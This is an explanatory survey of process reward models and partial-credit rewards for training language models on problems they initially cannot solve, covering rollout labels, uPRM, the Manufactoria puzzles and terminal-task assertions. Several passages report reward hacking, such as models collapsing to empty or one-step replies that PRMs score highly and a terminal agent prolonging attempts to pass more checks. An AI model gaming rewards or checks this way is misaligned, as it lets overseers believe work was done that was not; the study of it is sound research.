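A step can be good because it is correct, meaning that it follows from the problem and the steps before it. It can also be good because it makes eventual success more likely. Measuring the chance of success requires a model to finish the attempt, here called the completer. If the completer is $\mu$ and the attempt so far is the prefix $s_{1:t}$, the value of the prefix is

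$$Q^{\mu}(s_{1:t}) = \Pr(\text{correct final answer} \mid x,\ s_{1:t},\ \mu \text{ writes the rest})$$

A step's correctness and its value can differ. Restating the question is correct but brings the answer no closer, and a wrong step may do little harm if the completer later corrects it. A step's value, unlike its correctness, also depends on which completer continues from it.

Published definitions often don't separate whether a step is correct from whether it can lead to the right answer. In *AutoPRM* (2024), human annotators read the standard solution and look for the first step that is either incorrect or makes the right answer unreachable unless the model revises it. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) counts a step as correct if at least one correct solution contains it, and assumes that any incorrect step leads to a wrong answer. The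 bakery problem breaks that assumption, because a model can divide 48 rolls by 4 trays without a valid reason and still reach the correct answer of 12.

Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, trained one model to predict both correctness and value. On a benchmark of flawed solutions, a model trained only on correctness was better at spotting errors early in an attempt, and a model trained only on value was better later. The combined model beat both throughout.

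### People, proof checkers and judges

The most direct way to label steps is to ask people. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) introduced PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems. A model built on GPT-4 wrote the solutions. Labellers saw each problem with its final answer and marked steps as positive, neutral or negative, and the training labels stop at the first mistake. To use labellers' time well, the team favoured solutions that their current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the PRM had to be wrong about at least one step in each.

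"Let's Verify Step by Step" used its process reward model (PRM) to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems, more than majority voting or a reward model trained only on outcomes.

Human labels can work on a zero-success task because a labeller can approve the first half of an attempt that fails. The labeller has to be able to check steps, which is often easier than finding them. But labellers can judge whether a step is correct more reliably than whether it is useful. Someone who doesn't know how to solve a problem may confirm that every line of a calculation is valid without knowing whether the calculation helps solve the problem.

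Programs can also check whether a step is correct. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each written step into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and labels the step correct if Lean accepts it. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) builds symbolic chains of reasoning in which every step lists its supporting facts and the rule it applies, so a program can test whether the conclusion follows. Neither check requires an existing solution to the problem. Translation into Lean is the weak point. In one example, *LeanPRM* gave a mathematically sound step a negative label because the Lean version referred to a library result in a form that the installed library didn't accept.

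A stronger language model can replace the human labeller. Chen, He and colleagues took their correctness labels from DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model than the 3- to 8-billion-parameter models they worked with. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses the reasoning model QwQ-32B to label the steps of systems that search for documents before answering. In a sample of 50 attempts, QwQ-32B's labels matched human ones on 84% of steps. A second audit compared its labels with a frontier model's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for steps of pure reasoning. Although the reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit and were judged on a vague criterion (whether the reasoning added useful information), they are the kind of step that a mathematics PRM has to score.

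### Completing the attempt from each step

Human labels are expensive, so many PRMs learn from labels based on value. Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, introduced the standard procedure:

1. A model writes a solution and a program splits it into steps.
2. After each step, a completer writes $N$ continuations.
3. A program compares each final answer $a_j$ with the reference answer $a^*$.
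4. The step gets a hard label, which records whether any continuation succeeded, or a soft label, which records the share that did:

$$y_t^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if some } a_j = a^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

The knowledge in the step labels comes from the answer key and from the completer, the model that continues a solution from each step. Peiyi Wang and colleagues used LLemma-7B, an open mathematics model, as the completer and sampled eight continuations per step. They had fine-tuned it on MetaMath, a dataset built by expanding the training problems of GSM8K and MATH. When they instead fine-tuned a completer on GSM8K with the questions it would label removed, its labels were markedly worse. Part of the supervision therefore came from worked solutions to the same problems, even though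 nobody labelled steps by hand.

Reinforcement learning with the step scores raised Mistral-7B from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With a reward model that scored only whole solutions, Mistral-7B reached 81.8% and 31.3%, so scoring steps contributed 2.3 of the 6.2 points gained on GSM8K and 1.7 of the 4.4 on MATH.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a PRM should reward the change in value from one step to the next:

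$$A^{\mu}_t = Q^{\mu}(s_{1:t}) - Q^{\mu}(s_{1:t-1})$$

"Rewarding Progress" argues that a step should be scored by how much it changes the completer's chance of reaching a correct answer. Otherwise a useless step gets a high score merely because it follows a good one. The paper also argues that the completer, which it calls a prover, should differ from the model in training. The usual update with outcome rewards already weights each step by its value under the model's own continuations, and subtracting the value before the step doesn't change the average update. Adding the model's own progress scores therefore leaves the average update pointing in the same direction as with outcome rewards alone.

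One of their provers takes the best of $K$ attempts by the model, judged against the reference answer. If the model succeeds from a prefix with probability $q$, this prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^K$. A step that raises $q$ from 5% to 15% raises the success rate of a best-of-4 prover from 19% to 48%, which makes a small improvement easier to detect. A prover can be weaker than the model it guides, as long as it succeeds more often after good steps than after bad ones. In experiments with Google's Gemma 2 models, training with progress rewards needed about a fifth to a sixth as many samples as training with outcome rewards and raised final accuracy by more than 6%.

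### When no completion succeeds

All of these labels fail on a task that the completer can't do. Suppose its chance of success is zero from the start and after every step of every attempt. Every soft label is then $0/N = 0$, and every hard label is 0 because no continuation succeeded. The best-of-$K$ prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-0)^K = 0$, and progress is $0 - 0 = 0$. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also tests labels based on the ratio of the value after a step to the value before it, which here would be $0/0$ and so undefined.

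If the model used to label the steps can't do the task either, all its attempts get an outcome reward of 0, so every step is labeled zero. Adding these labels to the reward changes nothing, because all the attempts being scored still have the same total reward and every GRPO advantage is still zero. The labels are dense, with one for every step, but they contain no more information than the single zero at the end.

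The bakery problem shows the difference the completer makes. The model's four-step attempt goes wrong at step 3, where it should take a third of the 18 unsold rolls. The table gives invented results for eight continuations after each step.

| Step in the attempt | Correct? | Weak completer | Strong completer | Very strong completer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 12 = 48 rolls baked | yes | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
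| 48 − 30 = 18 rolls unsold | yes | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| A third of 48 is 16, so the baker gives away 16 | no | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 18 − 16 = 2, so 2 rolls are left | no | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The weak completer makes the same mistake every time, so two correct steps get the same label as two wrong ones. A PRM trained on these labels would learn to score multiplying 4 by 12 as an error.

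With the strong completer, the soft labels are 0.75, 0.875, 0.125 and 0, and the sharp fall at the third step locates the mistake. These labels also give GRPO a training signal. Suppose a second attempt starts by adding 4 and 12, and the strong completer never recovers. The attempts' average labels are 0.44 and 0, so in a group of two their advantages are about +0.22 and −0.22, although both answers are wrong. But the strong completer could already solve the problem. Each of its successful continuations completes a correct solution, which a researcher could also use as a demonstration or cut into prefixes for POPE.

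The very strong completer repairs the mistake every time, so its labels place the error one step too late. Setlur and colleagues say this is why a very capable prover can be as useless as a very weak one. Progress rewards failed on Prakash and Buvanesh's star graphs even with provers that could do the task.

Using the model in training as its own completer doesn't avoid the problem. When the model continues a prefix it wrote, the result is another attempt by that model, and averaged over many prefixes, it succeeds exactly as often as a fresh attempt. In the earlier ten-step example, one attempt in about 170,000 succeeds. Sampling eight continuations after each of the ten steps adds 80 attempts per solution, so the model would have to label about 2,100 solutions on average to find one success. That success would be a complete correct solution, which training with outcome rewards could use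 without step labels.

A label of zero is also only an estimate from a limited sample, like a score of 0 out of 128. If a correct step leaves the completer with a 5% chance of success, all eight continuations fail 66% of the time. Sampling more continuations would eventually produce a success, but the number needed grows as the chance shrinks.

### Noise in rollout labels

Hard labels can also err in the opposite direction, by marking a wrong step as correct. If the completer recovers from a wrong step 5% of the time, the chance that at least one continuation succeeds is 19% with four continuations, 34% with eight, and about 96% with 64. Sampling more continuations therefore makes this error more likely. Peiyi Wang and colleagues saw this when they checked 160 steps from GSM8K by hand. Hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer were 86% accurate with four continuations and less accurate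 with more.

The labels are much worse on harder problems. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels with human ones on steps from PRM800K and found that only 61% to 67% were right, depending on the completer. Using a larger completer helped little, probably because larger models are better both at finishing correct work and at repairing mistakes. Qwen2.5 completers with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 61.0%, 61.0% and 63.1%.

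Xie and colleagues removed some of the false positives by having a language model read each successful continuation and discard those that had corrected the step being labeled. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the same size as the completer, label accuracy rose from 61.0% to 68.2%. They then retrained the PRM several times, replacing any label that differed widely from the PRM's own score with that score.

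This relabelling might correct a false zero on a correct step, but only if the PRM has learned from other steps what correct work looks like. It can't learn this if every label is zero, because the labels then don't distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones.

### Spreading the outcome over the steps

Some methods skip the continuations and learn step scores from outcome labels alone. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) labels every step of a successful attempt as right and every step of a failed one as wrong. To limit the damage from false labels, its PRM can also put some probability on a neutral option. Across many problems the errors partly cancel, and steps that appear mostly in successful attempts end up with higher scores.

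Implicit PRMs build the step scores into the form of the reward model. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, describe them as outcome models whose scores for unfinished attempts can serve as estimates of value. In the usual version, the score of an attempt $y$ compares its probability under a trained model $\pi_\phi$ and a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

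$$r_\phi(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ until the total is high for correct attempts and low for incorrect ones. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the total splits into one term per token, and the terms within a step add up to that step's score. PRIME, a reinforcement learning method built on this idea, keeps updating the scoring model with the outcomes of new attempts as the policy changes.

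The process reward model's supervision comes from whoever supplied the answer key. On a zero-success task, every attempt is labeled a failure, so training on those labels can only lower their scores. If the reward model still scores one step above another, it must have learned the difference from something other than that task's labels.

### The model's own token probabilities

Gadetsky and colleagues' method, uPRM, uses neither step labels nor reference answers. It is based on the idea that a language model's next-token probabilities already contain information about whether a step is right.

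The scorer, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, reads a problem and the steps of an attempt, with a plus or minus sign after each step. To test the hypothesis that the first error is at step $j$, a program puts a plus after each earlier step and a minus after step $j$. The score adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to those signs:

$$S(j) = \log p_j^{-} + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^{+}$$

In the bakery attempt, suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4 to a plus after the four steps. The probability that the first error is at step 3 is then $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7$, or about 0.50. The probability is $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$ for step 2 and about 0.09 for no error at all, so step 3 is the best guess.

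Scoring one attempt at a time in this way gives weak results, so uPRM puts about 13 attempts into one long prompt, each with its proposed signs, and scores them together. Earlier attempts then serve as examples for later ones. However, a batch looks consistent and scores well if every attempt is marked as having its error at the first step, or no error at all, so uPRM penalizes such batches. It then uses reinforcement learning to train a copy of the same 14-billion-parameter model to propose error positions with high joint scores. The copy trains on the PRM800K solutions without their labels.

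On ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which annotators marked the first error, uPRM scored 8 to 13 points higher than the same model did when it scored attempts separately. The table gives average accuracy on MATH-500 and two harder mathematics benchmarks after reinforcement learning with a reward from either an answer key or uPRM alone.

| Model in training | Answer key | uPRM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
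| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 47.3% | +4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | 54.3% | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | 48.6% | +0.9 |

uPRM is unsupervised in the sense that no person labelled a step or supplied an answer to train it. That is different from having no stronger source. The scorer has more than nine times as many parameters as the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and it may recognise errors that the smaller model can't. In this run, a larger model is teaching a smaller one through its judgements. The gain is smaller for the 7-billion-parameter models, as one would expect if part of it came from the difference in size, although three models are too few to establish a pattern.

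Other results suggest that a model's size affects how well it judges solutions. When Sun and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 models to find errors on ProcessBench, the 14-billion-parameter version scored 52.2 and the 7-billion one 32.6. Peiyi Wang and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter reward model choosing among a 70-billion-parameter model's solutions did worse than a majority vote. Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that joint scoring needs a capable model, and suggest that a more capable one could do the scoring for a smaller PRM. That might improve the results, but the method would then depend more on a stronger model for its supervision.

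A better test of self-improvement would use the 1.5-billion-parameter model's own starting weights as the scorer and problems that the model never solves. The published runs used problems from the harder levels of MATH, which these models already often solve.

### Generalising from solvable problems

A PRM can still help with a zero-success task if it learns to recognize good steps on problems where some attempts succeed, and that ability transfers to problems where none do. Multiplying correctly or checking a boundary case looks much the same in easy and hard problems, so the PRM might give credit for a sound first half of a solution even if no completer can finish it.

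ProcessBench gives some idea of how well this works, because its problems come from four sources, ranging from grade-school exercises to olympiads. The scores below are F1, which combines accuracy on flawed attempts with accuracy on correct ones. The first and third rows come from Sun and colleagues, the second from Xie and colleagues, and the last from Gadetsky and colleagues.

| Source of the step labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
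|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels, 7B PRM | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Continuations, 7B PRM | 48.7 | 32.5 | 20.6 | 19.9 |
| Copied outcomes with a neutral option, 7B PRM | 74.2 | 58.8 | 39.0 | 40.1 |
| Token probabilities, 14B uPRM | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 |

Every kind of PRM does worse on olympiad problems than on grade-school ones, and those trained on labels from continuations have the largest relative drop. Xie and colleagues' corrections raised the scores in that row to 77.9, 64.6, 44.1 and 42.8, so noisy labels cause much of the weakness. But the PRMs that do best on easy problems also lose a large part of their accuracy on hard ones. On Omni-MATH, uPRM located the first error in only 34% of flawed attempts and accepted only 48% of correct ones.

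The most common test of a PRM, best-of-$N$ selection, can't show whether the PRM helps on a zero-success task. The PRM picks one of $N$ finished attempts, and its score is the share of picks that are correct. On a zero-success task every attempt is wrong, so every PRM scores zero. The test can show whether a PRM generalises to new problems. Lightman and colleagues' PRM picked correctly on 72.9% of questions from recent science and mathematics exams, compared with 61.3% for majority voting. But the test separates PRMs poorly, and in Gadetsky and colleagues' comparison, ten PRMs had average scores between 60.0% and 60.8%.

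A more informative experiment would use problems that the model and the completer each fail in all 128 attempts, and would exclude them from the PRM's training data. Experts would mark the first error in a sample of failed attempts to test whether the PRM can find it. The model would then train on these problems with the PRM's scores, while a second copy trained for equally long with the scores shuffled among the attempts in each group. Shuffling preserves the size and spread of the rewards but removes their link to particular attempts. If the first copy solved more of the problems without help, as judged by an exact verifier, the PRM would have transferred something useful from its training problems.

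Setlur and colleagues come closest to this result. They report that a model trained with progress rewards solved hard problems that the starting model could not solve even with very many samples. But ordinary reinforcement learning can also make this possible, as it did on Qu and colleagues' hard problems, so a PRM has to be compared with continued ordinary training as well as with more sampling.

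### Exploitation during training

A model trained against a PRM learns whatever the PRM scores highly, including things that no labeller would approve. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a second PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used both PRMs in PURE, a training method that sets an attempt's reward close to its lowest step score. With the human-labelled PRM as the only reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in under 50 updates. Models trained with this PRM typically ended up writing empty or nearly empty replies, which the PRM gave a reward of about 0.65.

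With uPRM, the two mathematics models finished training without collapsing. Qwen2.5-7B collapsed after about 100 updates, but more mildly, writing one correct opening step and then stopping. For example, when asked for a coefficient of a parabola through two points, it replied that it would start by using the two points, and uPRM gave this response a reward of 0.98.

That score is reasonable for a PRM that measures correctness, because nothing in the reply is wrong. A PRM that measured value would score it lower, because it brings the problem hardly any closer to a solution. Taking the lowest step score makes this worse, because each extra step is another chance to lose reward, which favors an attempt with one safe step. When Gadetsky and colleagues trained another PRM by ordinary supervised learning on uPRM's labels, the model in training exploited the reward differently, by writing its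 whole solution as a single step. The empty replies disappeared, which suggests that they came from the pattern of the human labels and not from the way the PRM learned.

The usual safeguard against collapse is to add an outcome reward, but doing so on 10% of the data didn't reliably prevent it, and in one run with the human-labelled PRM the collapse came earlier. The safeguard is even weaker on zero-success tasks, where a serious but failed attempt and an empty reply both get an outcome reward of 0, so only the PRM's score distinguishes them.

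PRMs can also become outdated during reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, using Math-Shepherd to choose among Mistral-7B's solutions to MATH problems gave 37.3% accuracy, compared with 35.1% for majority voting. After Mistral-7B had trained on Math-Shepherd's scores, majority voting was more accurate, at 42.3% compared with 41.1%. Peiyi Wang and colleagues think the PRM was no longer good enough for the improved model.

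*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) concludes that learned PRMs let models exploit step rewards in the way that exact checks had stopped them from exploiting outcome rewards. The paper replaces learned PRMs with programs that check each operation's result against a declared type. This prevents many exploits, but only in work made up of operations whose results can be checked this way.

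### Hand-built steps for one AIME problem

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) give the clearest demonstration of what accurate partial credit can do. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single problem from AIME 2025, which asks how many pairs of integers from −100 to 100 satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The equation factors into two lines, which contain 67 and 51 such pairs. Both lines pass through (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

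The model's success rate rose from 3.9% to 10.2% when only the correct answer was rewarded, and to 92.2% when intermediate steps were rewarded. Clay and colleagues see this as evidence against the view that reinforcement learning can only make a model's existing solutions more frequent.

Clay and colleagues based the step rewards on the known solution. They divided it into five milestones, from setting up the factorisation to subtracting the shared pair, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. A 32-billion-parameter model judged which milestones each attempt had reached. An answer of 117 earned the full reward of 1 regardless of the judge's decision, and 118, the result of forgetting the shared pair, earned 0.6. They also penalised attempts that repeated steps to collect more credit or left out the final answer. Before the model could learn from partial credit, someone had to solve the problem,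 predict the most likely mistake and guard against exploitation of the rewards.

The success rate on this problem was also above zero, at 3.9%, so a group of eight attempts would contain at least one correct answer 27% of the time. Clay and colleagues did test models that started with a zero success rate, both on this problem and on the simpler task of producing a particular film quotation. For the quotation task, the dense reward was the similarity between the model's text and the quotation.

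| Task and model | Before training | Reward for success only | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| AIME problem, same model with the answer suppressed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Quotation, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Quotation, Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Quotation, Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Dense rewards helped every model in the table that already succeeded occasionally, but none that started at zero. For the AIME problem, Clay and colleagues had caused the zero success rate by training the model against the correct solution. Its average reward under the dense scheme still rose to about 0.6, the reward for reaching all five milestones or for answering 118. The model may have learned most of the method from partial credit while still avoiding the answer that the earlier training had suppressed, in which case its success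 rate understates what it learned.

Clay and colleagues trained and tested on the same problem, so the model could also have learned to answer 117 without sound reasoning. However, they found valid solutions that took a different route from the one used to build the milestones. Testing the model on the same equation with different coefficients or bounds would show whether it had learned the method.

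## Partial credit from test cases: the Manufactoria experiment

Clay and colleagues had to solve an AIME problem before they could reward progress on it. Partial credit is often easier to give on programming tasks, because a test suite runs a program on many inputs and a wrong program can still pass some of the tests. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used this kind of partial credit to train a model on puzzles it had never solved.

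### The puzzle language

Manufactoria is a Flash game from 2010 in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured squares. Sun and colleagues turned the game into a small programming language with two main kinds of node. A puller removes the first colour on the tape and uses that colour to determine the robot's next node, while a painter adds a colour to the end. The factory accepts a robot by sending it to the exit, and rejects it by sending it to a dead end or leaving it in an endless loop.

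The main experiment used a family of puzzles called HAS. Each requires a factory that accepts every tape containing a given sequence, such as blue, red, red, red (BRRR), and rejects all others.

The model couldn't have memorised the solutions, because solutions to the original game exist only as images on old websites, the text language was new, and Sun and colleagues generated their own puzzles from templates. The method is more familiar, since textbooks on string matching describe a machine that tracks how much of the sequence it has just read. In a published failure, the untrained model proposes exactly this machine but doesn't implement it correctly. It leaves out the keywords that declare each node's type, and it rejects the robot at the first wrong colour instead of searching the rest of the tape.

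### From no successes to nearly all

Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the HAS puzzles in 128 attempts each. The 100 test puzzles alone account for 12,800 failures, which puts the average success rate below about 0.023%. Sun and colleagues then trained it with GRPO on 742 other HAS puzzles, using three versions of the reward.

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 for passing every test, otherwise 0 (binary) | no progress |
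| Fraction of tests passed | early progress, then a plateau after about 100 steps with almost no complete solutions |
| Fraction of tests passed for about 100 steps, then binary | below 1% complete solutions for about 450 more steps, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

The model trained in two stages also solved the test puzzles. All three versions used the same tests, so partial credit improved the results without adding new information about the answers.

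The model probably wrote some correct programs during the long plateau. Each step included 768 attempts, so if one program in 1,000 was correct, the 450 steps would have produced about 350 successes. The first stage only had to produce occasional successes, which binary reward could then reinforce. All the puzzles share one method, so a success on one also helps with the others, which may explain the sudden rise in the success rate. A 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model showed the same pattern.

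### Ten tests for one puzzle

With $K$ tests, let $s_k$ be 1 if the program passes test $k$ and 0 if it fails. The two rewards are

$$R_{\text{binary}} = \prod_{k=1}^{K} s_k \qquad\qquad R_{\text{partial}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k$$

If a program fails one test, the product of its test results is zero, but their average still counts the tests it passed. Step scores estimated from rollouts are all zero when no continuation reaches a correct answer. Tests don't need a continuation, because each one checks what the program does with one input, even if the program is wrong.

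In ten tests invented here for the BRRR puzzle, the factory should accept BRRR, BRRRB, RBRRR, BBRRR and BRBRRR, and reject the empty tape, RRR, BRR, BRRB and RBRRBR.

| Program | Tests passed | Partial reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects every tape | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rejects at the first wrong colour | 7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Starts again after a wrong colour, but ignores that a B may begin a new match | 8 | 0.8 | 0 |
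| Correct | 10 | 1 | 1 |

If the four wrong programs form a group, their average partial reward is 0.5 and their advantages are −0.5, 0, +0.2 and +0.3. Training therefore reinforces the two programs that search for the sequence. With binary reward, all four advantages are zero.

A program that rejects every tape scores 0.5 without reading any colours. In a group of eight where the other seven programs don't run, its advantage is about +0.44, so training makes it more likely. If the model then writes it every time, all the rewards are equal and the training signal disappears again. A factory that recognises BRRR correctly but sends the matching robots to the dead end also scores 0.5, although one change would fix it.

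Such cases suggest why the fraction of tests passed worked better as a first-stage reward than as the only reward. It keeps giving some wrong programs more reward than others, whereas binary reward reinforces only complete solutions.

The first stage didn't work on a harder family, PREPEND, in which the factory has to put given colours at the front of the tape. The share of tests passed rose a little and then stalled, and the model never produced a complete solution. Painters add colours only at the end, so the factory has to move the whole original tape behind the new colours. If the given colours are BR, a program that paints them at the end gives the right result for a tape that is empty or already reads BR, but passing those tests doesn't bring the model closer to a complete solution.

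### Replay, feedback and curriculum

Sun and colleagues tried to shorten the plateau on HAS. When a puzzle came up again, they included up to three of the model's recent successful attempts at it in the new group. This replay made the sudden rise come earlier, but the model then improved more slowly than without it. After a failed attempt, they also showed the model the tests it had failed and let it continue. Combined with replay, this also made the rise come earlier, but training became less stable, and the model often kept its wrong solution despite the feedback.

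A curriculum could replace the partial-credit stage if it contained the right puzzles. The model first practised three basic families, then either REGEX, where the factory matches patterns of colours, or COMPR, where the factory reads the tape as a binary number and compares it with a threshold. REGEX and COMPR are about equally difficult, but the model mastered HAS only after REGEX. After COMPR, its success rate stayed low. Both versions had practised writing factories, so learning the syntax evidently wasn't enough, and the easier task had to exercise the missing skill, as with the star graphs.

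The tests of wider transfer used a different task, writing programs that simulate bouncing balls. The model could already solve some of these problems, so it trained with binary reward throughout. It then solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined skills it had learned separately. Its success rate fell to single digits on the hard versions and stayed near zero on problems with special starting conditions that make the ball's path repeat exactly.

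### Ordinary programming problems

Partial credit has helped less on mixed collections of programming problems. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared rewarding the fraction of tests passed with binary reward, across three models and two training algorithms. Partial credit changed average single-attempt accuracy by between −2.2 and +0.3 points and lowered pass@16 by about two points in every comparison. Starting with partial credit and switching to binary reward a third of the way through training made almost no difference.

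On 392 problems where every attempt in a group had failed, an update based on partial credit barely changed the probability of a known correct solution. In one problem, each entry of a grid has to become the product of all the other entries, modulo 12,345. A program that multiplied everything into one enormous number and then divided passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another program took a more promising approach but passed none because of a logical error. DeepSeek-R1, used as a judge, classified 57% of the 392 problems as cases where the update favoured an attempt with the wrong approach and penalised one that needed only small repairs.

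These results don't contradict the Manufactoria experiment. Most of the problems in this collection were solvable with binary reward, and solving one often reveals little about the next, whereas the same method helps on all 742 HAS puzzles. It is unclear how well partial credit works on a varied set containing only zero-success problems.

### T1 and the source of its assertions

In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) applied partial credit to much longer tasks. They trained a Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters to work in a Linux terminal, where one task can take hundreds of commands. Each task has assertions, which are separate checks on the result, and the reward is the number that pass divided by 20.

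The reward is based on the number of assertions passed rather than the fraction, because passing 10 of 20 usually takes more work than passing 2 of 4. Oddly, this means that completing the median task, which has only four assertions, earns 0.2, while passing half the assertions in a task with 20 earns 0.5.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 terminal tasks, the model's score rose from 49.4% to 64.0%. An earlier run with binary reward reached only 47.2%, but it used different tasks and a weaker starting model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of partial credit. The training algorithm also mattered. The 64.0% came from PPO with a learned estimate of expected reward. GRPO with the same reward and tasks scored 51.7% after both 10 and 20 steps, while PPO scored at least 55% at both points.

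Another model wrote the assertions. In *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro 639 existing tasks with solutions. The model extended each solution, then rewrote the assertions and instructions to match. The researchers kept a new task only if its solution passed its assertions, and they repeated the process for 15 rounds.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 90% of first-round tasks within four attempts but only 2.5% of last-round tasks. It could write tasks it usually couldn't solve, because adding a step to a known solution is easier than finding the whole solution from the instructions. The supervision still came from a source that had a solution to every task. Some assertions also check intermediate results, so the reward includes information about part of the method, as it does with Clay and colleagues' milestones.

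An agent can also earn credit without doing the intended work. Yang and colleagues saw a smaller model prolong its attempts to pass more checks. They used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to screen out tasks with weak assertions or shortcuts, but the checks run in the environment the agent controls, and nothing detects tampering.

### Problems with a built-in score

Some problems allow partial credit without a test suite. In the traveling salesman problem, for example, any order of visiting the cities is a valid route, and a program can measure a route's length without knowing the shortest one. Even if every route the model proposes is longer than the best known route, training can reinforce the shorter ones.

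*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) uses such scores to train GPT-OSS 120B on a single open problem at a time. One is Erdős's minimum overlap problem, in which the integers from 1 to $2n$ are split into two sets of equal size. For each possible difference, one counts the pairs, with one number from each set, that have that difference. The question is how small the largest of these counts can be, relative to $n$, when $n$ is large. The model writes programs that construct candidate splits, and a formula turns each candidate into a proven upper bound. Smaller upper bounds earn more reward.

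The previous record was 0.380924. Sampling 25,600 attempts without training lowered it to 0.380906, and the full method lowered it to 0.380876 with the same number of attempts. Sampling alone therefore accounts for 18 of the 48 millionths gained. The full method also lets the model build on its earlier attempts, and an experiment on speeding up a GPU program separates the effect of this from the effect of training. The table gives the best running time in microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human program.

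| | Each attempt starts afresh | Attempts build on earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Training | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Training made little difference until the model could build on earlier attempts. The training objective also mattered, because ordinary reinforcement learning seeks a high average score, while a discovery needs only one exceptional result. Yuksekgonul and colleagues instead weight attempt $i$ by

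$$w_i = \frac{e^{\beta R_i}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta R}]} - 1$$

where $R_i$ is its score and a larger $\beta$ favours the best attempts more strongly. With the ordinary objective, the best program took 1,986 microseconds even when attempts built on earlier ones.

Favouring the current best can make the model abandon an approach that starts badly but has more potential. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a bonus for unusual word choices that lead to internal states a small network predicts poorly. The bonus improved average results on five of six mathematical problems. But the method discards groups in which every attempt has the same score, so the bonus can't help when the score gives no signal.

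The search for a better bound started from random constructions and didn't need anyone who could already beat the record. For some of the other problems, the search started from human or AI work, including a contest program good enough for fifth place. The method also needs a graded score, which a proof checker that only accepts or rejects doesn't provide.

### When writing tests requires a solution

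Tests specify what a solution must do, but the model usually has to work out how. For HAS, a simple text search can check whether a tape contains BRRR, so nobody has to build a factory to write the tests. Likewise, a calculator can produce the expected results for a harder Manufactoria family, in which the factory must add 8 to a binary number, although none of the four models that Sun and colleagues tested on the hardest families could build the factories.

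Other tests can check a property of the output. For example, a sorted list must be in order and contain the same items as the original, and checking this doesn't require a sorting program. If the output is harder to check, a slow program may be able to compute the correct answer for small inputs. Sun and colleagues used such programs to build tests for contest problems, where the challenge is to find a faster method.

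Writing tests requires a solution when the correct output can only be found by doing the task. The tests for both Sancaktar and colleagues' programming problems and the terminal tasks came from existing solutions.

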